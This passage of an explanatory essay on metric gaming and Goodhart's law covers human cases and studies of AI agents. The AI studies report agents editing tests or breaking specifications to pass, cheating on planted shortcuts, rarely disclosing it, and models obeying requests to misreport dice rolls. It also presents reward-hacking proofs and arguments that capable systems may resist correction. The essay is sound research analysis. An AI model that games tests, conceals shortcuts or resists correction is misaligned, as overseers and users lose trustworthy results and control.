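| NHS targets: hospital and ambulance trusts | 7–33% | Organisations in the studies reviewed | Inspections and spot checks | Pressure from the target |
| Air and exhaust tests: Chinese cities, carmakers | 55% of cities, none for carmakers | Cities over ten years | Break in the readings at the cutoff | Automatic reporting |
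| AI benchmarks: developers | None | | New test sets and hidden scores | Not established |
| AI agents | 33% | Runs on hacking puzzles with no rule against cheating | Audit of every run | Instructions |

Almost none of these rates can be compared with one another, so we can't tell from the table whether teachers are more honest than finance chiefs. New York's 44% covers only papers on which a mark or two would change the result, and as a share of all papers it is 5.7%. The Chinese 55% is the share of cities that falsified data on at least one day, while the share of blue-sky days falsified was 3.1%. Yelp's 16% is the share of reviews that its software found suspicious, and some of those were honest. The figures for companies and NHS trusts are both shares of organisations, but the company figure includes an estimate of undetected fraud, while the NHS figure covers only what inspectors happened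 to find.

Comparisons within a case are much safer, so the evidence for each condition below comes mainly from changes within a single case.

### Who records the measurement

The strongest evidence is that gaming is more frequent when the people being judged produce the data themselves. In 2012, New York schools that still marked their own papers raised 12.3% of borderline scores to the pass mark, compared with 0.4% in schools whose papers went to central markers. In China, reported dust rose by 24% to 32% in cities that had automated their monitors, compared with nearby cities that had not. Authorities made both changes in some places before others, so a general trend can't explain the results.

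An independent recorder is less useful when the people being scored can control what it records. Officials in Xi'an stuffed yarn into the detectors, and Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Performance, not theatre* advises governments not to rely only on data from the people they are judging, and suggests checking that data against audits, outside data or reports from users. England's patient survey, one such check, showed far fewer visits under four hours than hospitals had recorded.

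### Whether there is a sharp cutoff

A cutoff strongly affects where gaming happens. In New York, score inflation was nearly eight times as common among exam papers close to a pass mark as among all exam papers. But a cutoff alone does not always lead to gaming. Colombia's poverty score had a cutoff for several years before any bunching appeared, and New York's centrally marked tests for younger pupils had important cutoffs but showed no bunching.

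We don't know whether cutoffs increase total gaming, because none of these scorers removed a cutoff and kept the reward. Under the 90% rule, a bus depot at 60% had no realistic hope of a bonus. If the city instead paid the bus company £1,000 for every percentage point of punctuality, that depot would gain from false entries too. Removing the cutoff might only spread the gaming out, and it would be harder to detect without a notch in the data. Chinese cities also under-reported dust by more than falsification near the cutoff could explain.

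### The size of the stakes

The evidence on whether higher stakes increase gaming is mixed. Cheating roughly doubled in Chicago's weaker classes when scores began to have consequences, and the gap between official and real fuel consumption grew once European taxes and standards rewarded low official figures. But in New York, the share of borderline scores that were inflated fell from 60% to 42% as pressure on schools increased, and teachers in schools that could earn bonuses inflated scores no more than other teachers did.

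The bonus result should carry extra weight because it comes from a randomised experiment. It may still be weak evidence about large personal rewards, since the bonus depended on the whole school's results and one inflated paper would hardly have affected it. If New York's teachers mainly wanted to help pupils pass, the bonus did not change what they gained from each extra mark. Stakes probably matter only when they depend on the particular score someone is about to alter.

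A test on AI agents was also inconclusive. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave five models 20 short coding tasks. Each task came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one specification required a palindrome checker to ignore punctuation, but a program that did so failed one of the tests. An agent could pass all five tests only by breaking the specification or editing the tests.

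Some agents received a message about repeated failure and criticism, and others received a threat of shutdown. Across both groups, the messages raised the odds of cheating by 76%, but the effect was not statistically significant after the planned correction for testing several hypotheses. In a later analysis of the three models that cheated, the message about repeated failure raised the rate from 68% to 86%, while the threat of shutdown, which is closer to a test of higher stakes, left it nearly unchanged at 67%.

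### The cost of gaming and of improving

Making gaming harder usually reduces it. By the Kenyan study's estimates, a small reward would bring far more extra texts than extra calls. Hotels with a rival next door had more negative reviews than other hotels on the site where posting was free, but not on the one that required a paid stay. When a researcher closed off shortcuts in a test of AI agents, exploits fell by 88% and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

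The ease of finding a shortcut may also explain why one agent can have very different rates on different tasks. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, planted opportunities to cheat in most of ten kinds of assignment. In the writing task, for instance, a log file revealed where to find another candidate's story. GPT-6 Sol cheated in all of the writing tasks and none of the software tasks. Averaged over the ten kinds, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. (One of the ten measures how far an agent's estimates shift towards the user's opinion, so the average is not strictly a share of runs.)

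Two older models cheated less than newer ones, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues and so had fewer chances to cheat. They also cheated less often after finding a clue. Cheating rates also varied with the harness for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which cheated in 41.6% of cases with Meta's own harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one.

There is less evidence about how the difficulty of honest improvement affects gaming. AI agents cheat more on harder versions of the same tasks, which is what we would expect if difficulty encourages gaming. None of the cases involving people includes a change that only made honest work easier. English hospitals under heavy pressure admitted more patients as well as removing more from their lists, so those being scored may improve a good deal when they can, even if they could also game the metric.

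### Disclosure

The Kenyan study provides the cleanest test of disclosure because it randomly assigned who saw the formula. Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%, but that figure doesn't measure the share of people who gamed it. The evidence from Colombia is weaker because officials there all learned the formula at about the same time.

Secrecy protects a metric less well if the people being scored can experiment, as spammers do with search rankings. Secrecy can also leave honest people unsure what the scorer wants. Five of the seven models that Ozer and Nti tested cheated in 65% to 100% of runs. The researchers then told the models that the specification took priority over a conflicting test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the models cheated in the next 280 runs.

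That instruction explained the goal without revealing anything new about the scoring. Ozer and Nti added it after seeing the main results, but a fall to zero is far too large to be chance. In some of the earlier cheating, the agents may therefore have been guessing which of two conflicting demands mattered more. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, so it was hardly being deceptive in those runs. But across all five models, only 30% of cheating runs included a clear explanation, even though the agents had nearly always recognised the conflict in their reasoning.

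### The chance and price of being caught

Scrutiny seems to reduce gaming, but it usually coincides with other changes. Score inflation in New York fell sharply in 2011, after a newspaper exposed it and the state banned re-marking. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the kink at zero profit vanished from American companies' annual accounts but survived in their quarterly accounts, which auditors don't have to check. This is better evidence than the New York case because the same companies produce both sets of accounts.

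Ozer and Nti varied only scrutiny, by telling some agents that a human auditor would review every file change. The odds of cheating fell by 40%, but this effect, too, was not statistically significant after correction. The notice cut GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate from 97% to 75% and Kimi K3's from 95% to 43%, while the rates of the other three models that cheated hardly changed. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected someone was testing their honesty did not cheat less often.

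Almost none of this evidence separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the chance of being caught. The evidence on hotel ownership comes closest, because companies with many hotels, which had more to lose from exposure, seem to have faked fewer reviews. Ozer and Nti cite research on crime in which the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Nobody has tested whether that also holds for gaming metrics, so the city can't tell from these cases whether to pay for more inspectors or raise its fines.

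### Whether the scorer can change the metric

The evidence on whether changing a metric reduces gaming is weak, because scorers tend to change a metric when they already suspect gaming. Google's updates cut affiliate spam, but the spam gradually returned between updates. England's limit on waits for operations fell every year and produced no bunching, while the fixed four-hour emergency limit produced a large spike. However, the two targets differed in many other ways. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, repeatedly retraining the rule helped for about four rounds and then made it worse.

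The Blavatnik School recommends revising a gamed measure even when the headline figures look good. But each revision makes it harder to tell whether performance has improved since the previous year.

### Lying about a die

Gaming can also make people feel guilty, and laboratory experiments can measure how much guilt deters them by removing nearly every other deterrent. Usually, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and is paid more for higher numbers. Nobody can prove that any one person lied, but honest reports average 3.5 over many rolls, so a group's average shows how much its members lied.

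Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies that used dice, coins or similar tasks. They put the results on a common scale, on which honest reporting gives 0 and always claiming the best outcome gives 1. For a six-sided die,

standardised report = (average report − 3.5) / 2.5

The average was 0.234, which corresponds to an average report of about 4.1. At a dollar a point, honest people would earn $3.50 on average and complete liars $6. The average participant would earn about $4.09, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

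This average shows that many people forgo money they could claim by lying, even when nobody can catch them, which the simplest models of strategic behaviour do not allow for. It isn't a gaming rate, because the same average would result if 23% of people always claimed a six and everyone else told the truth, or if a larger number exaggerated a little.

The sums in these experiments are small compared with the stakes of a career or a large derivatives contract, and most participants act alone. *Performance gaming* (Benaine, 2020) found that psychology and economics mostly study what leads individuals to game, while research on organisations is still developing. How far the result applies to hospitals or banks is therefore uncertain.

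People may be less honest when they can delegate the lie. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 597 Americans into four groups. One group reported ten die rolls themselves, and the other three left the reporting to a simple computer program.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who chose honesty |
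|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing exact rules for the program | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train it | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The 95% is unusually high, probably because the rolls appeared on a screen and participants may have thought the researchers could see them. But that was true of all four groups. People were much more willing to ask for profit than to spell out a lie. A minister who demands that hospitals deal with 98% of patients within four hours, and lets hospital managers choose how, is somewhat like the person turning the dial.

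### The same test for language models

Köbis and colleagues also gave language models and people written requests to misreport the rolls. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. In this test and a similar one about tax, people obeyed only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money. The result is sound, but it measures obedience, because the models had nothing to gain. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

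Newer tests of models acting for themselves have other flaws. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models gave advice that revealed the truth, but honesty was also the most profitable choice in that game. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models often broke public promises, but they had been prompted to maximise their outcome.

For now, tests that give an agent a real task and a real shortcut are better evidence of how honest models are than asking them what they would do. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's hypothetical dilemmas, but cheated in 86% of the coding runs.

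### Results when nobody was looking for a scandal

Well-known cases like these nine over-represent gaming. Reviews that collect studies by subject have less of this bias. *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (Gerrish, 2016) pooled research on public bodies that set performance measures and use them to run their services. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016), Gerrish found 49 suitable studies containing 2,188 estimates.

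On average, performance management improved performance slightly. Measurement alone had a negligible effect, while systems that followed recommended practices, such as training and support from leaders, had two to three times the average effect. One of those practices is making the system voluntary, so some of the difference may exist because better-run organisations volunteer.

In *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?*, George and van der Wal also found a small positive effect of linking public employees' pay to performance. The effect was smaller in experiments and in studies with more than one source of data, as one would expect if some of the apparent gain came from records that overstated performance. The Public Policy Institute for Wales's review, *Performance management and Public Service Improvement* (2014), found that most empirical studies reported benefits, although commentators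 stressed distortion.

These averages count against the idea that metrics usually do more harm than good, but they don't show how often metrics are gamed. If a hospital reports a four-point rise in the share of patients treated on time after a target is set, the whole rise could come from faster treatment or from false records. A meta-analysis that relies on the hospital's figures would record the same effect either way. An average can also hide serious failures. If nine services improve by two points and a tenth gets worse by eight, the average is still a gain of one point. To separate gaming from improvement, each study would need a second measure that the organisation could not influence, such as the satellite measurements of China's air.

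## Whether gaming is inevitable

The reviews of public bodies found that metrics did a little good on average, which is hard to reconcile with the popular belief that people will always game a metric until it is useless. That belief combines three claims, each of which could be true without the next: every imperfect metric has a loophole, somebody will exploit it, and the gaming will make the metric worthless.

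### Why there is nearly always a loophole

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the claim about loopholes a precise form. They studied AI agents that earn points under a reward function, a formula for valuing what an agent does. A policy is a complete rule for how the agent acts, and a stochastic policy may leave some choices to chance. The designer's formula (the metric) and the true one (the goal) are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

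J_metric(π′) > J_metric(π) but J_goal(π′) < J_goal(π)

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes things worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can use any stochastic policy, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies equally.

The proof relies on the fact that value is linear. To find a policy's value, one multiplies the reward for each action in each situation by how often the policy leads to it, then adds up the results. Suppose that bus passengers value a punctual arrival and a served stop equally, but the city counts only arrivals:

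goal = arrivals + stops

metric = arrivals

A depot that skips two stops to gain one punctual arrival raises the metric by 1 and lowers the goal by 1. A better metric shrinks the loophole but doesn't close it. If the city also counted each stop at 0.9, the depot could gain 20 punctual arrivals by skipping 21 stops, which would raise the metric by 1.1 and still lower the goal by 1. In general, if **m** and **g** are arrows of length one pointing in the directions that increase the metric and the goal fastest, a step in the direction **m** − **g** raises the metric and lowers the goal unless the arrows coincide.

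This argument requires that the agent can take a small step in any direction, which may be impossible if it has only a finite list of options. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards only the attic and the bedroom. No switch among the eight combinations raises the reward and lowers the value, because each extra point of reward adds 1 to the value and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1. But such a switch exists if the robot can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Changing from cleaning only the kitchen to tossing the coin and cleaning nothing else raises the average reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the average value from 1 to 0.5.

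Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, there is a safe metric that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition to this result and proves that agents face a similar problem when they plan with an inaccurate model of the world. But the scorer may not have found a safe metric. For example, if the owner rewarded only a clean attic, the robot would score more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both of the other rooms.

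*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition of a safe metric is too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues accept that it may be. A pair of policies counts against a metric however small the harm and however unlikely the agent is to find it. But gaming, as defined here, doesn't require harm. Even under the safe metric, a robot that cleans the attic instead of the kitchen gains a point while its owner gains nothing. It is therefore very nearly true that imperfect metrics have loopholes.

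### What the metric leaves out

The theorem does not show how much damage a loophole can do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this for metrics that omit some of what people value. In one of its examples, the total value of a website's recommendations is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and page space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

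Suppose the metric includes only revenue and quality, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. These starting values are invented.

| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Metric | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Metric at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Improving the metric helps at first because the site starts with too little revenue and quality. After the balanced stage, each further gain in the metric reduces diversity and well-being by more than the gain is worth.

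Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that continuing to optimise any fixed, incomplete metric can make people worse off by any amount, under two conditions. The first is that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns. The second is that an attribute the metric omits can fall far enough to do that much harm. In the table, diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, so the total ends only slightly below where it started. At the English hospital that neglected its follow-up eye appointments, the omitted attribute could fall much further.

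Two remedies follow from the same model. One is to keep revising the metric. Revenue and quality are the right attributes to reward at the start, and once all four attributes are equal, the site should stop or change the metric. This works if the agent wastes nothing, moves slowly compared with the revisions and does not obstruct them. The other is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. Combining the two leads to the best possible outcome in the model.

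### Whether somebody will exploit it

Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues trained agents on hand-built, flawed reward functions in nine settings, and reward hacking occurred in five. The settings were not a random sample, so the result isn't a general rate of hacking, but even deliberately flawed metrics did not always lead to it.

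AISI's finding that every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes sounds much stronger. But if a model cheats in a share p of its runs, independently each time, the chance of seeing it cheat at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that cheats in 1% of runs has a 99.3% chance of cheating at least once in 500 runs. In the Cybench audit by Kouremetis and colleagues, each model tried 23 puzzles, so a model that cheated on 10% of puzzles would have had a 91% chance of cheating at least once. A finding that every model cheated is therefore compatible with cheating rates from about 1% to nearly 100%.

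For the same reason, observing no cheating doesn't prove that a model never cheats. The one model that never cheated in that audit could have a true cheating rate of up to about 12%. Ozer and Nti's 280 runs without cheating are stronger evidence, and suggest a rate below about 1% for the models and tasks in that test.

The formula also applies to people. If each of 1,000 teachers has a 0.5% chance of altering answers, at least one will almost certainly do so. The claim that somebody will game a widely used metric with something at stake is therefore probably true but not very informative.

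The harm done by a few people gaming a metric depends on how selective the scorer is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants fake perfect results and nobody else scores as high. If the scorer accepts the top 500, 2% of those accepted are cheats, but if it accepts only the top 10, all of them are. Search engines and leaderboards are closer to the second case because people look mainly at the top results, so a low overall rate of gaming can still ruin the part of the ranking they see.

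### Whether gaming makes a metric worthless

Suppose that a metric is the goal plus some error, and that the error includes whatever gaming adds. Both average zero, vary independently and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case reduces to

expected goal = reading × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

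where Var is the variance. If both variances are 1, a reading of 4 implies an expected goal of 2. The reading is twice the expected goal, but a higher reading still means a better result on average.

The last column of this table replaces the normal error with one that has the same variance but heavier tails, so extreme errors are more common. Its probability density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)².

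| Metric reading | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

A reading of 10 requires a very large result, a very large error or some of both. If errors are normally distributed, large errors are as rare as large results, so each accounts for half of the reading. If errors are heavy-tailed, a very large error is much more likely than a very large result, so the expected result falls towards its average of zero.

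El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a goal with a fixed range and an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. They suggest that with such errors, selecting too small a share of candidates can be counterproductive. If the metric's correlation with the goal is 0.9, the scorer should select at least about the top half. At 0.99 the minimum is about the top 14%, and safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. But if the goal has heavier tails than the error, the metric works very well for the highest-scoring candidates.

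Whether gaming produces heavy tails probably depends on how much one trick can add. An extra essay mark in New York added only a few points, but a link farm can make a page's rank hundreds of times higher.

These results assume that errors are unrelated to the goal, but people who are doing badly often have the most reason to game. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. With normal distributions, their formula is

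expected goal = reading × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if weak performers game more. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, a reading of 4 implies an expected goal of −1, so choosing the highest scorers is worse than choosing at random. This can't happen if the goal varies more than the error, as Majka and El-Mhamdi assume. The goal then keeps rising with the metric, although the correlation between them fades among the highest scorers. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. Their example of the strong form has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest.

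### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues tested what happens when an AI system optimises an imperfect metric increasingly hard. AI developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised answers against a small model and checked the results with the large one.

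The small model's score kept rising, while the true score, from the large model, rose and then fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one that scored highest, the true score followed

R = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's original ones, while α and β depend on the small reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, it peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

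Normally distributed errors alone can't explain the fall, because the true score would then have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in training, the reward model may give a high score to an answer that is far too long. Reward models with more parameters or more data were more robust. Systems with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters over-optimised by about the same amount, but the comparison covered only those two sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation.

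*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern for training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original system, works if the reward model's errors have light tails. If the errors have heavy tails, a system can still earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones may not.

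Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the benefit of more data by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger model in place of people. The best achievable true score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only 40%.

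This study and the one by Gao and colleagues measure the gap between a small model and a large one, but not the further gap between the answers people choose and what they really want. Optimisation could therefore go wrong sooner in practice.

### The case for presuming the worst

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make perhaps the strongest case that heavy optimisation will end badly. They argue that an AI system never fully meets the objective its developers set, because its size, data and training are limited. The objective also never quite matches what the developers want, since nobody can translate human preferences perfectly into a formula. The system's behaviour will therefore always differ somewhat from what the developers intended. Strong optimisation can turn that difference into behaviour that works against their intention, and nobody can tell in advance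 at what point this will happen. A capable system would also have reason to resist correction, so passing that point might be irreversible. Maier, Maier and David conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports part of this with a proof. It considers agents judged by a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, in a world where most possible outcomes are nearly worthless to people. A sufficiently capable agent tends to produce a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. An incompetent agent does not. For example, a coding agent for an electricity grid that acted at random would struggle even to get a change accepted.

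Marklund and colleagues also prove that, even with the same imperfect reward, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Developers would still have to find the right limit for a real system.

A gap between a metric and its goal does not have to grow into a collapse. Maier and colleagues treat collapse as the plausible default because the conditions for a better outcome are narrow, but the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to meet one of those conditions, light-tailed errors. Some metrics have also stayed useful under years of pressure. ImageNet's ranking of models held up after a decade of reuse, and under England's four-hour target, fewer emergency patients died than expected, despite some gaming.

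Scorers can also stop without knowing the breaking point in advance if they have a second measure that the scored party can't influence. They can watch for the metric rising while the second measure falls, as Gao and colleagues did with their large model. This reply is convincing for schools and hospitals, where outsiders can mark exams or count deaths, but weaker for very capable AI agents, which may find ways to influence the second measure too.

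In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that AI systems cheat and flatter because companies train them by relentlessly optimising imperfect metrics. He recommends using simpler metrics that are harder to game and confining AI systems to clearly defined kinds of work. Simpler metrics are risky because they may leave out more of what people value, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model these omissions cause the harm. Confining an AI system to one kind of work fits their results better, because it limits how many of the omitted things the system can affect.
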